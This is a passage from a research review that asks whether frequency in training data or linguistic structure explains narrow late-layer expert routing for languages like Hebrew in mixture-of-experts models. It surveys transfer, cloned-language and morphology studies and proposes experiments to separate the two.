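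In the regressions, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax at all nine sentence positions tested. The regressions gave each language its own baseline as a source and as a target, which should absorb much of any general advantage from having more training data. The result is therefore good evidence that relationships between languages matter in addition to the amount of data.

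It's less clear that syntax is the reason. Languages with similar syntax also tend to share tokens and related words, and the study had too little data to separate these influences. Transfer between languages with different scripts was still above the control level, so shared tokens can't explain all of the transfer.

Boguraev and colleagues then compared typology with the amount of data directly, in mGPT, a model trained on 61 languages. They expected common languages to be good sources of transfer and rare ones to be good recipients. Instead, languages that were good sources also tended to be good recipients. The researchers call these languages hubs, and they tested what predicts a language's hub score:

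| Correlation of hub score with | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Embedded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the other languages tested | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Number of training documents | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Typological centrality, a language's average similarity to the others, predicts hub scores better than the amount of data does in all three cases, though only slightly better for pronoun gender. The researchers conclude that training data had little effect, but they call these correlations underpowered, since each covers only seven to 13 languages. With seven languages, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.65 to 0.83, so a strong effect of data remains possible.

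The researchers also measured data indirectly, using the number of documents per language in mC4, a public web collection that supplied much of mGPT's training text. Documents vary in length, and mGPT was also trained on Wikipedia, so the counts may not match the actual amount of training text in each language. Such errors would usually make the correlation with data look weaker than it is.

Centrality also depends on the choice of languages. Twelve of the 15 are Indo-European, so a language is central in this sample mostly because it resembles other European languages. The sample doesn't include Hebrew, and Japanese is far from most of the others.

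These results concern grammatical distinctions that languages share, whereas the verb-marking experiment concerns a step that only one of the two languages needs. The number direction determines whether a verb is plural, but the model still has to produce *sono* in Italian and *are* in English. The hub scores also use the strongest effect in any layer, so they don't isolate the effect of the last layers. Typology seems to influence which languages can help one another, which could affect how much text a language needs.

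### When every language has the same amount of text

Zhao, Ziser and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of help in *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations* by reducing the data for individual languages. They trained a multilingual model on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 33 languages, about 200 megabytes each, and a separate model for each language. The multilingual model used the architecture of XLM-R, which fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right. The results are therefore about how a model represents words and bear only indirectly on output in today's models.

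For each language $\ell$, the researchers calculated a matrix $\Omega_\ell$ that records how the vectors from the multilingual model vary together with those from the single-language model. They then factorized all the matrices jointly:

$$\Omega_\ell \approx U_\ell \Sigma_\ell V^\top$$

The matrix $V$ is the same for every language and describes a set of directions in the multilingual model. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma_\ell$, called the language's signature, measure how strongly language $\ell$ uses each direction. A high average across these entries means the multilingual model represents the language well.

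Most languages had similar averages, but Chinese and Japanese were lower, even though they had as much text as the rest. Converting both languages to Latin letters and retraining the models largely closed the gap in every layer after the initial token vectors. The conversion didn't change the languages' grammar, so grammar can't explain the original gap. Their writing systems, with thousands of characters, are a better explanation.

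This test avoids the main weakness of Verma and colleagues' romanization experiment, in which the romanized text was much rarer in training than text in the original script. Here the romanized text replaced the original. Some information was still lost, since the romanized Chinese had no tone marks and many different words became identical.

Relationships between languages were visible despite the equal data. When Zhao and colleagues grouped languages by their full signatures, the result resembled the family trees that linguists draw. They then cut one language's text to 10% of its original amount and retrained the models, repeating this for five languages:

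| Language with 90% less text | Relatives among the 33 languages | Change in average signature |
|---|---|---|
| English, French | Several | Little |
| Korean, Turkish, Vietnamese | None | From about 0.3 to nearly 0 |

The same loss of data had very different effects depending on which other languages were in the mixture. A shared alphabet isn't enough to explain this, because Turkish and Vietnamese also use Latin letters. But English and French share far more vocabulary with other languages in the set, so the benefit could come from similar words as well as similar grammar. With only five languages, the comparison can't separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar.

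If this also holds for larger models that generate text, a language's share of the training data doesn't fully measure how much relevant text a model has seen. Hebrew may benefit from text in Arabic, its largest relative, while Japanese may have to rely more on its own text because it has no major relative. That could offset some of Japanese's estimated sevenfold advantage over Hebrew in Qwen3's training data, which would help explain why routing collapses in both languages.

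Zhao and colleagues also report almost no correlation (−0.02) between signature averages and "data size" in a public version of XLM-R, which its developers trained on unequal amounts of text. "Data size" here means the number of grammatically annotated words in the test data, not the amount of text the model was trained on, so this result isn't evidence against the frequency explanation.

In *Double Trouble*, a newer study with equal data, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested how a second language changes a model's English. They trained 40 small models with the same architecture and tokenizer, either on English alone or on equal amounts of English and one other language. The second languages were Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian and German.

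The researchers aligned the internal spaces of each pair of models using 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English terms fell between pairs of opposites, such as white and red or local and global. Bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting points differed from one another. This was true on average even when the bilingual and English-only models had seen the same English documents.

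The effects did differ by second language. The same English concept could move in opposite directions along a scale in different bilingual models. But the researchers found no clear pattern by script or language family, and they trained each bilingual condition from only one random starting point. This is a serious limitation because chance differences were large, with English-only models disagreeing by 2.26 on the researchers' scale. With the same English text, a second language typically added 0.16, or about 7%. A difference between the French and Dutch models could therefore easily be chance.

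The effect was also largest in the middle layers and smaller towards the output, and Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test what the models write. Their study shows that adding a language can change how a model represents English, but it provides little evidence about whether grammar shapes the writing stage.

### Are some languages harder to model?

Researchers have argued for years about whether complex word formation makes a language harder for models to learn. They mostly compare agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, Finnish and Japanese, tend to give each grammatical feature its own ending, so words can be long. In fusional languages, such as Spanish and Russian, one ending often expresses several features.

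In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) first confirmed that models do worse on agglutinative languages. They found the gap in existing multilingual models and in 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. The gap remained after they controlled for the number of training tokens.

They then tested three possible reasons. The first was that tokenizers split words at the wrong places in agglutinative languages, but by their measure the splits matched word structure better in those languages (66% against 53%). The second was that agglutinative text takes more tokens. It did take 3.5% more, but this didn't predict performance. The third was that languages with the same nominal amount of text had received different amounts of content.

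To test this, Arnett and Bergen used another set of single-language models, Goldfish, whose developers had adjusted each language's data for its byte premium. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that no language is harder to learn because of its morphological type, and that differences in dataset size account for the gap.

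*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) disputes that conclusion. The Goldfish models differ from the earlier ones in languages, vocabulary sizes and training text as well as in the byte adjustment, so any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. A p-value of 0.077 isn't evidence that no gap exists. If there were no gap, a difference at least this large would appear in only about one of every 13 repeats.

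Poelman and colleagues consider the byte premium an interesting way to equalize data, and they suggest testing it more cleanly by training two models with the same language, tokenizer and architecture, one with the adjustment and one without. But they also point out that Arnett and Bergen's result can be read in the opposite way. Writing systems encode morphology, so a language may need more bytes partly because of how it builds words. The adjustment would then account for morphology, so the smaller gap wouldn't show that morphology has no effect.

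Their most general objection is that perplexities in different languages aren't comparable. Suppose a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a sentence asking whether someone can play chess. An English model might have 22 on "Do you know how to play chess?" and 18 on "Can you play chess?" Both are correct translations, but the choice between them determines which model looks better.

Poelman and colleagues propose a different way morphology could make prediction harder. They count how many different tokens follow a given token inside words, which indicates how many options a model has at that point. In translated European Parliament proceedings, the average was 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. The three agglutinative languages in the sample had the highest values and more even distributions over the options.

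This could be relevant to output because the late layers have to score each of those options. A language with more possible endings might need more varied computation in those layers, even with plenty of data. Poelman and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They didn't test whether their counts predict model performance or examine any model's internal vectors.

Shani and colleagues take a middle position in their survey. They treat morphology as an interaction effect that can look harmful with one tokenizer or amount of data and mostly disappear with another. This fits the evidence better than a fixed ranking of hard and easy languages, although the survey relies partly on Arnett and Bergen's disputed result. They also note that researchers have studied syntax much less than morphology in this context, and that basic word order doesn't reliably predict perplexity.

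A larger comparison suggests that data matters more, but it barely tests grammar. Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024), in *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?*, measured how well six families of models sort short texts by topic in 204 languages. They used decision trees, which repeatedly split the languages into groups with different scores, to see which factor produced the first split. The factors were share of pre-training data, general availability of resources, language family and script.

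For languages that a model had seen in training, the first split was on the language's share of the training data in 22 of 31 comparisons, and on general resource level in most of the others. For unseen languages, the first split was on script or language family. This contrast is partly built in, because unseen languages all have essentially no training data, so data size can explain little of the difference between them. The comparisons also didn't include morphology or word order, so family is the only stand-in for grammar. Finally, the first split identifies only the most useful single factor, and the others may still matter.

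### Why scores don't reveal the computation

Even if we knew whether linguistic properties affect performance, we still wouldn't know what happens inside a model, because two models can work in much the same way and differ in accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' test with Susan and Mary, the English-only model's top prediction was correct 97.5% of the time and the Chinese-only model's 57.5%, yet both models used nearly the same arrangement of attention heads.

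The reverse can happen too. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen3 kept to the intended language about equally well in Spanish and Bengali, but disabling the late-layer experts exclusive to each language did far more damage in Bengali.

Perplexity also depends on how predictable the text itself is. If a word in one language could end in any of four equally likely ways and the context gave no clue, even a perfect model would have a perplexity of 4 at that point. In a language with two equally likely endings, it would be 2. This difference wouldn't mean that the model had learned the first language less well or given it fewer resources.

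Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal's task is even less directly related to how a model produces output, since a model can identify a text's topic without writing a sentence in the text's language. Poor scores might come from problems in the early or middle layers.

### Which operations, and how many resources?

Which operations a language needs is a separate question from how much of the network a model devotes to them. Zhang and colleagues' experiment answers the first question for one small part of English. Usage entropy addresses the second, but it doesn't show what the experts do.

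Chen and colleagues found that in Qwen3, Chinese was in the group with the highest entropy of expert usage and Swahili in the group with the lowest, as the amount of data predicts. If the number of experts depended only on the number of grammatical operations, Swahili should use more experts than Chinese, because a Swahili verb can carry markers for its subject, tense and object, while Chinese verbs hardly change their form.

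Hebrew is similar. Its verbs change with person, number, gender and tense, so writing Hebrew probably requires more choices between word forms than writing English does. Yet the original Qwen3 model used fewer late experts for Hebrew than for English, and continual pre-training increased that number without changing the operations that writing Hebrew requires.

Grammar may still affect how many resources a model needs for a language. One expert can perform many operations, so a language with complex morphology doesn't necessarily require more experts. The model might instead need more training text to produce the language's word forms reliably with the same experts, or it might make more errors when the router sends the language's tokens to only a few experts. None of these studies measured how many late experts two languages with different grammars use when a model has seen equal amounts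 of both from the start.

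## Which experiments would separate frequency from linguistic properties?

Some tests that could separate frequency from linguistic properties take only a few hours with an existing model. The more decisive ones involve training new models on constructed languages, so that researchers can change frequency while keeping grammar exactly the same.

### Measuring the missing languages

The easiest experiment requires no training. Researchers would run the FLORES-200 translations into Chinese, Afrikaans and Faroese through Qwen3-30B-A3B and record usage entropy in each of the last layers, as Bar Joseph and colleagues did for Hebrew. Only the language would vary, since the model and the content of the text would stay the same. Afrikaans and Faroese are related to English but rare in pre-training data. Usage entropy should therefore collapse for those two languages if scarcity is the cause, and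 for Chinese if distance from English is the cause. Chen and colleagues have already measured Chinese in this model and released their code, so they would mainly need to report figures for the last layers.

A set of four rare languages could help to separate script from grammar. Yiddish is a Germanic language written in Hebrew letters, and Maltese is a Semitic language, related to Hebrew, written in Latin letters:

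| | Germanic | Semitic |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | Faroese | Maltese |
| Hebrew letters | Yiddish | Hebrew |

If rarity is enough to cause collapse, all four languages should collapse. If script is the cause, only Yiddish and Hebrew should, and if Semitic grammar is the cause, only Maltese and Hebrew should. The contrasts aren't perfect, because Maltese has borrowed many words from Italian and Sicilian, and Yiddish spelling shows most vowels while Hebrew spelling omits them. Still, rarity alone couldn't easily explain a collapse in only the Hebrew-script pair or only the Semitic pair.

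Researchers could also use an existing model to test whether the frequency of individual words matters, as opposed to a language's share of the data. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt a standard test of English grammar in which a model should give the correct sentence of each pair a higher probability. They kept the grammatical contrasts but used common, rare or very rare words. The very rare words were typically about 160 times less frequent than the common ones. Sentences with rarer words had much lower probabilities, but the accuracy of the seven base models was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. Accuracy fell little on agreement between words, and fell most where the model had to know a property of a particular word, such as its gender or whether it can take an object.

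White and Arase didn't study routing, but their method would also work for Hebrew. Researchers could write sentences with common words and sentences with rare words, keeping the structures and the number of distinct tokens the same. If token frequency causes the collapse, the sentences with common words should spread over more experts than those with rare words. If both sets collapse equally, the language's overall share or amount of text is a more likely cause.

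### A regression over many languages

With measurements for 100 languages or more, researchers could estimate several effects at once:

$$D_\ell = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{share}_\ell) + \beta_2\,\text{fertility}_\ell + \beta_3\,\text{script}_\ell + \beta_4\,\text{distance}_\ell + u_{\text{family}} + \varepsilon_\ell$$

$D_\ell$ is the drop in usage entropy between the middle and last layers for language $\ell$. Script is 1 for a non-Latin script and 0 otherwise, distance is grammatical distance from English, $u_{\text{family}}$ accounts for similarities among related languages, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the remaining variation. Each $\beta$ estimates how the drop changes when one property changes and the others stay the same. The frequency explanation predicts a clearly negative $\beta_1$, because a larger share should mean a smaller drop.

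The trouble is that these properties rarely change separately. If the other predictors explain a fraction $R^2$ of the variation in log share, the variance of the estimate of $\beta_1$ grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

With an $R^2$ of 0.9, the variance is ten times as large, so 200 languages would give about as much precision as 20 languages with unrelated properties.

Even a larger sample couldn't show what happens when a language's share of Qwen3's training data is between about 2% and 22.8%, because on Takase and Honda's estimates no language falls in that range. The estimates for rare languages are also crude, with Dutch rounding to zero. Errors in a language's share would make frequency look less important and could make a correlated property, such as script, look more important. Researchers could reduce these errors by using OLMoE, whose training data is public, and counting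 the text in each language directly. But almost all of that data is English, so the range of shares would be even narrower.

Whether to include fertility is also unclear, because rarity can cause high fertility, but leaving it out mixes any independent effect of the tokenizer into the other estimates. Reporting both versions would show how much the conclusion depends on this choice. A regression could make one explanation more plausible than another, but only an experiment that changes the training data can separate properties that always occur together.

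### Training one language at several shares

A more direct test would train several mixture-of-experts models on English and Hebrew, with Hebrew making up 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the text. The models would share the same architecture, total number of training tokens, and tokenizer, built from equal amounts of both languages. Late usage entropy should rise with Hebrew's share if frequency is the cause, and stay flat if only grammar matters.

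Training a second set of models with Dutch in place of Hebrew would show whether the language makes a difference. If the frequency explanation is right, the curves for both languages should be the same when they are tokenized equally well. Harrasse and colleagues have come closest to this design by varying the share of English from 20% to 90%, but their models have no routers.

The table shows what each share would mean in a model with 64 experts per layer and eight per token, as in OLMoE, trained on 30 billion tokens. The last column is the minimum effective number of experts if load balancing is perfect:

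| Hebrew's share | Hebrew tokens | Minimum effective experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 billion | 8 |
| 5% | 1.5 billion | 8 |
| 20% | 6 billion | 13 |
| 50% | 15 billion | 32 |

The shape of the curve could help identify the mechanism. In this model, balance doesn't require Hebrew to use more than eight experts until its share passes 12.5% (8/64). If the load-balancing penalty causes most of the widening, the curve should stay low until about that point and then climb. With four experts per token instead of eight, the bend should move to about 6%. But if the late layers mainly need more text to learn from, entropy should already rise between 1% and 5%.

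Load balancing also makes it misleading to compare two languages within the same model. In a balanced mixture of two languages, unevenness in one has to offset unevenness in the other, so at equal shares their usage entropies will be nearly the same however different their grammars are. To see an effect of grammar, researchers should compare Hebrew in one model with Dutch in another, at the same share.

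### Share and amount

Raising Hebrew's share while keeping the total fixed also raises the number of Hebrew tokens, since

$$\text{Hebrew tokens} = \text{share} \times \text{total tokens}$$

The total number of training tokens also has to vary to separate the effect of the amount of text in a language from the effect of its share. For example, a model trained on 30 billion tokens with 1% Hebrew and one trained on 6 billion tokens with 5% Hebrew both have 0.3 billion Hebrew tokens in their training data. If the amount of text determines the routing, these two models should give the same result. If the share determines it, the 6-billion-token model should instead match one trained on 30 billion tokens with 5% Hebrew.

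Many of these comparisons need no extra training, because researchers can save a model partway through a run. The saved versions they compare should have the same learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step and usually falls towards the end of training. For this reason, *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) compared models only while the learning rate was constant.

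The amount of English still changes, and this can have a large effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave their bilingual and English-only models the same amount of English, the models typically differed by 0.16 beyond chance variation. When both models instead trained for the same total time, so that the bilingual model saw half as much English, the difference was 0.53. With separate English documents for each model, the differences were 0.18 and 0.32. A Hebrew experiment should therefore also compare the models both ways, with equal amounts of English and with equal total training time.

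Training a separate model on each language keeps languages from competing for a share of the training data. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that models trained this way develop internal representations that researchers can align. The alignment improves with more data, larger models and more closely related languages, so both the amount of text and the relationship between languages matter even when neither language dominates. This design wouldn't reproduce the routing collapse, though, because a balanced router trained only on Hebrew has to spread Hebrew over all its experts.

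### Copying English

Hebrew and Dutch differ in much more than grammar, including the subjects people write about and the quality of the available text. A cloned language avoids these differences because it is a copy of a natural language in which every token has a new ID number. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, made one by adding 2,048 to each English token's number, so token 195 became token 2,243. The copy has the same grammar, meanings, word frequencies and word splits as English but shares no tokens with it.

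Researchers could test the frequency explanation by training a mixture-of-experts model on 99% English and 1% cloned English, then comparing expert-usage entropy in the last layers on the same passages in each version. If the clone's entropy collapses, grammar can't be the reason, because both versions have the same grammar. A model trained on equal amounts of both would serve as a control, since any difference between the two versions would be due to chance.

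Earlier studies with cloned languages asked how models transfer knowledge between languages, and none of them looked at routing. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, trained models on pairs of languages, taught them a reasoning task in English and tested them in the other language. Replacing English with a clone cost little:

| Test language | Real English | Cloned English | Clone, with words out of order |
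|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |

Models can evidently connect two languages without shared tokens. Word order mattered more than shared tokens, since accuracy fell much further when the researchers randomly swapped words in both languages' training text. When they replaced the second language's text with random words at their normal frequencies, accuracy fell to between 34% and 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

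Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, varied the share of a clone. They trained small dense models on 1.2 billion tokens of English books and measured perplexity (lower is better):

| Training text | Main English | Each clone |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 21.9 | n/a |
| English only, one-tenth as much text | 48.4 | n/a |
| 50% English, 50% clone | 26.1 | 26.1 |
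| 90% English, 10% clone | 22.5 | 32.8 |
| 50% English, nine clones at 5.6% each | 24.6 | 33.4 |
| Ten equal copies of English | 35.5 | 35.7 |

In the model with 90% English, the clone's perplexity was 32.8 and English's was 22.5. The two had the same grammar and tokenization, so frequency alone can make a model much worse at predicting a language.

But the clone did far better than English did with the same small amount of text and no other language (48.4). Training on the main English text helped about as much as doubling the clone's own text would have. More surprisingly, the last two rows of the table show that the model predicted each clone better when one copy of English dominated than when there were ten equal copies, even though each clone had less text. How well a model learns a language therefore depends on the rest of the mixture as well as the language's own frequency, even when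 grammar is constant.

Schäfer and colleagues found that the imbalance made the clone more similar to English inside the model. The average similarity between the vectors of matching tokens was 0.02 in the model with equal shares and 0.28 in the one with 90% English. In a routing experiment, a rare clone might therefore use many experts simply because its vectors are close enough to those of English to be routed the same way. Hebrew couldn't benefit from similarity to English to the same extent, so wide routing for the clone wouldn't rule out scarcity as the cause of the Hebrew collapse, though narrow routing would be much more informative.

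The benefit was smaller for real languages. When French made up 10% of the text, the model learned it as if it had 1.05 times the actual amount of French data, or 1.27 times when French could share tokens with English. Imbalance didn't make the representations of French and English more similar, and the benefit to French disappeared with longer training.

The order of the training text also needs to stay constant. In one run, Schäfer and colleagues made the clone 10% of the text in the first half of training and 90% in the second. Its overall share was 50%, but its perplexity was 24.4 instead of 26.1. When they switched entirely from English to the clone halfway through, perplexity on English rose above a billion. Continual pre-training on Hebrew also puts most of the Hebrew last, which is one reason to use the same mixture throughout a new experiment.

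### A clone that is far from English

Dufter and Schütze also made a clone with the words of every sentence in reverse order. Their model scored 0.70 out of 1 on matching words and sentences between English and the ordinary clone, but only 0.01 with the reversed clone. Perplexity on new text hardly changed (217 and 209), so the model had learned the reversed text about as well but hadn't connected it to English.

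A reversed clone could therefore stand in for a language that is far from English but no more complex. Comparing it with an ordinary clone at the same share would test the effect of distance. Their models fill in missing words using the text on both sides of them, so reversal may be harder for a model that writes from left to right. Researchers would need to check this by training a model on reversed English alone.

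Clones can also isolate the effect of tokenization. *Wine is Not v i n* (2021) describes experiments that split English and cloned English into larger or smaller pieces. The models could match the two versions even when the pieces differed in size, though they generally did best when the sizes were similar. For a routing experiment, researchers could give one model a clone made of whole words and another a clone spelled letter by letter. The language and its share of the *content* would be the same. The letter-by-letter clone would need more tokens, so one comparison should match the number of tokens and another the number of sentences.

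Von Rad and colleagues found that better tokenization mainly affected the earlier layers. They trained 39 dense models with about a billion parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or in pairs with English. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, but one divided them among 419 languages and another among these five. Representations of translated sentences matched much better with the five-language tokenizer than with the 419-language one in the first nine of the 16 layers. In the later layers, the match was close with either tokenizer.

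Under every tokenizer, English helped the model predict French, made little difference for German and slightly hurt predictions for Arabic and Chinese. Von Rad and colleagues call this a script barrier. However, French and German are related to English as well as sharing its alphabet, so grammar and vocabulary could equally explain the result. Testing a clone of English that the tokenizer processes as a different script would separate these explanations.

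### Changing one part of the grammar

Researchers can also keep a language's share of the training data fixed and alter one feature of its grammar. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) does this with real text, changing one property at a time to produce combinations that are unusual in human languages. The altered versions were often harder for models to learn, but errors introduced while altering the text may have contributed.

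Experiments that alter a language can mislead if the alteration also makes the language more complex or more random. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that this is why models struggle with some artificial languages. In one well-known experiment, the hardest "language" consisted of randomly shuffled words, while several other unnatural languages were almost as easy as English.

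Random shuffling makes text less predictable, even for a perfect model. A sentence of ten different words has 10! possible orders, so a random order adds $\log_2(10!) \approx 21.8$ bits of information that no model can predict, or about 2.2 bits per word. Reversing the sentence adds none, because reversing it again recovers the original. A fair alteration should be reversible in this way, so that any remaining difference comes from how hard the text is to learn.

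To test whether having many verb forms narrows late routing, researchers could add one of twelve endings to every English verb, chosen by the person, number and gender of its subject. The ending adds no information if the sentence already makes those features clear. But the new language has more tokens than English, so it needs a control. In the control language, each verb could have one fixed ending from the same twelve, whatever its subject. Both languages would then have the same endings, but only the first would require verbs to agree with their subjects.

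A simpler experiment is to replace each letter with an unused character, which changes the script but leaves grammar and spelling patterns intact. Serbian allows a similar test without invented characters because it is already written in both Cyrillic and Latin. Researchers could train a new model on more Cyrillic than Latin text, reversing the usual proportions.

Altered languages reproduce only some of the differences between natural languages. English with extra verb endings still divides up meanings as English does and comes from text about the same people and places. Grammatical features in natural languages also occur together, and some make up for others. For example, a language with rich verb endings can often omit its pronouns. Adding a feature to English may therefore have a different effect from the same feature in Hebrew. The alterations may also be too small to have much effect.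 *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that models learned each natural language about as easily as its altered versions, which suggests that a single alteration matters less than all the other differences between languages.

### Why rarity and structure must vary together

Testing frequency and grammar in separate experiments would miss cases where one changes the effect of the other. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (Zhang, 2026) gives a small example from Japanese past-tense verbs. Verbs that double a consonant after a stem ending in *e* made up 37 of the 3,958 verbs but accounted for 30% of one model's errors and 43% of another's. Another 119 verbs that double a consonant after *i* had a lower error rate.

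Zhang attributes the errors to a combination of rarity and structure. But the verbs with *e* are structurally different and also a third as common as the *i* verbs, so rarity alone might explain the gap. Reducing the *i* verbs to 37, the same number as the *e* verbs, would show whether the vowel matters. Zhang instead removed whole types of verbs from both the training and test data. Removing the *e* verbs raised one model's accuracy by two points, but taking difficult verbs out of the test would be expected to produce about half of that gain by itself.

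### A combined experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors. For late routing, the following factors would cover the main explanations:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Share of the training text | 1% or 20% |
| Language added to English | Ordinary clone, reversed clone, or clone with twelve agreement endings |
| Tokenizer for the added language | Whole words where possible, or single letters |
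| Model | Mixture of experts with a load-balancing penalty, the same model without it, or a dense model |

That makes 36 combinations, or 108 models if each combination is trained from three random starting points. The 5% and 50% shares could be limited to the most informative combinations, along with the control language for the endings. The architecture, total number of tokens and source text would stay the same.

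In the models with routers, researchers should mainly measure usage entropy in a set of final layers they choose in advance, both on existing passages and on text that the model generates. They should also disable the same number of late experts for each language to see how much output in that language depends on them. In the dense model, they could apply the entropy formula to each neuron's share of the total activity to see whether late processing also narrows without a router.

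The next table shows what each explanation predicts for a balanced mixture-of-experts model with whole-word tokens. The figures are effective numbers of experts out of 64. They are invented, and only the pattern matters:

| Explanation | Clone, 1% | Reversed, 1% | Endings, 1% | Clone, 20% | Reversed, 20% | Endings, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 12 | 12 | 12 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
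| Distance from English alone | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Number of word forms alone | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Languages with more forms need more text | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The last row shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of grammar depends on the amount of data. At 1%, the language with agreement endings uses half as many experts as the ordinary clone, but at 20% the difference is gone. A researcher who tested only the 20% models would conclude that grammar doesn't matter, while testing only the 1% models might lead them to think its effect is permanent. The intermediate shares would show how much more text the harder language needs.

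If tokenization alone is responsible, the three languages should behave alike at both shares, with narrow routing whenever the model sees single letters. If the load-balancing penalty is responsible, the difference between the 1% and 20% shares should mostly disappear when the researchers turn the penalty off. Turning it off might make the router send every language to a few experts, which would make the comparison uninformative. A useful alternative would be to calculate the penalty separately for each language, which would push the router to spread even the rare language across more experts.

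Each claim has a result that would count heavily against it:

| Claim | Result that would refute it in these models |
|---|---|
| Narrow routing requires a different grammar | The ordinary clone collapses at 1% but not at 20% |
| Frequency alone determines how many experts a language uses | Languages with different grammars use different numbers of experts at the same share and amount |
| Agreement endings affect late routing | The language with agreement and its control match at every share |
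| Tokenization affects late routing | Whole-word and single-letter versions match at every share |
| The load-balancing penalty causes the widening | Entropy rises with share just as much without the penalty |

"Match" here has to mean that any difference is too small to matter, not merely that it is statistically insignificant. Showing this requires enough runs to estimate the difference precisely. If results vary between random starting points with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two conditions with $n$ runs each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. An interaction compares four conditions, so its standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{4/n}$, and estimating it as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many runs per condition. Three runs per condition may not be enough. A pilot with the ordinary clone would provide an estimate of $\sigma$.

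### Small models and large ones

A well-equipped university group could run this experiment. Von Rad and colleagues used about 7,260 hours on two kinds of AI chip to train their 39 models, or roughly 186 hours per model. At that rate, 108 models would take about 20,000 hours. Mixture-of-experts models of a similar active size would take somewhat more, because they have more parameters to store and move between chips.

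Much smaller models can help test the design. Dufter and Schütze trained each of theirs in under 40 minutes on a single graphics card. But a model that is too shallow, like Harrasse and colleagues' four-layer ones, may not have a separate output stage. A very small training run also includes too little text in the rare language. At 1% of Schäfer and colleagues' 1.2 billion tokens, a clone would have only 12 million tokens.

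It's harder to know whether the results would hold for a model the size of Qwen3. Schäfer and colleagues found that a rare clone gained more from English in a 300-million-parameter model than in an 85-million-parameter one. But Dufter and Schütze found that a larger model connected English and its clone less well, apparently because it had room to learn them separately. They trained on only 228,000 words, which is very little text for their larger model, so the ratio of model size to training text may matter more than size itself.

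Repeating the most important conditions at three or more sizes would show whether the effects grow or shrink. Researchers could also add cloned English to an existing model, making it 1% or 20% of the new text in a run like Khandelwal and colleagues' further training of OLMoE. This wouldn't reproduce training from scratch, because the model would already have been trained on English, but it would show whether a full-sized router assigns more experts to a new language when only its frequency changes.
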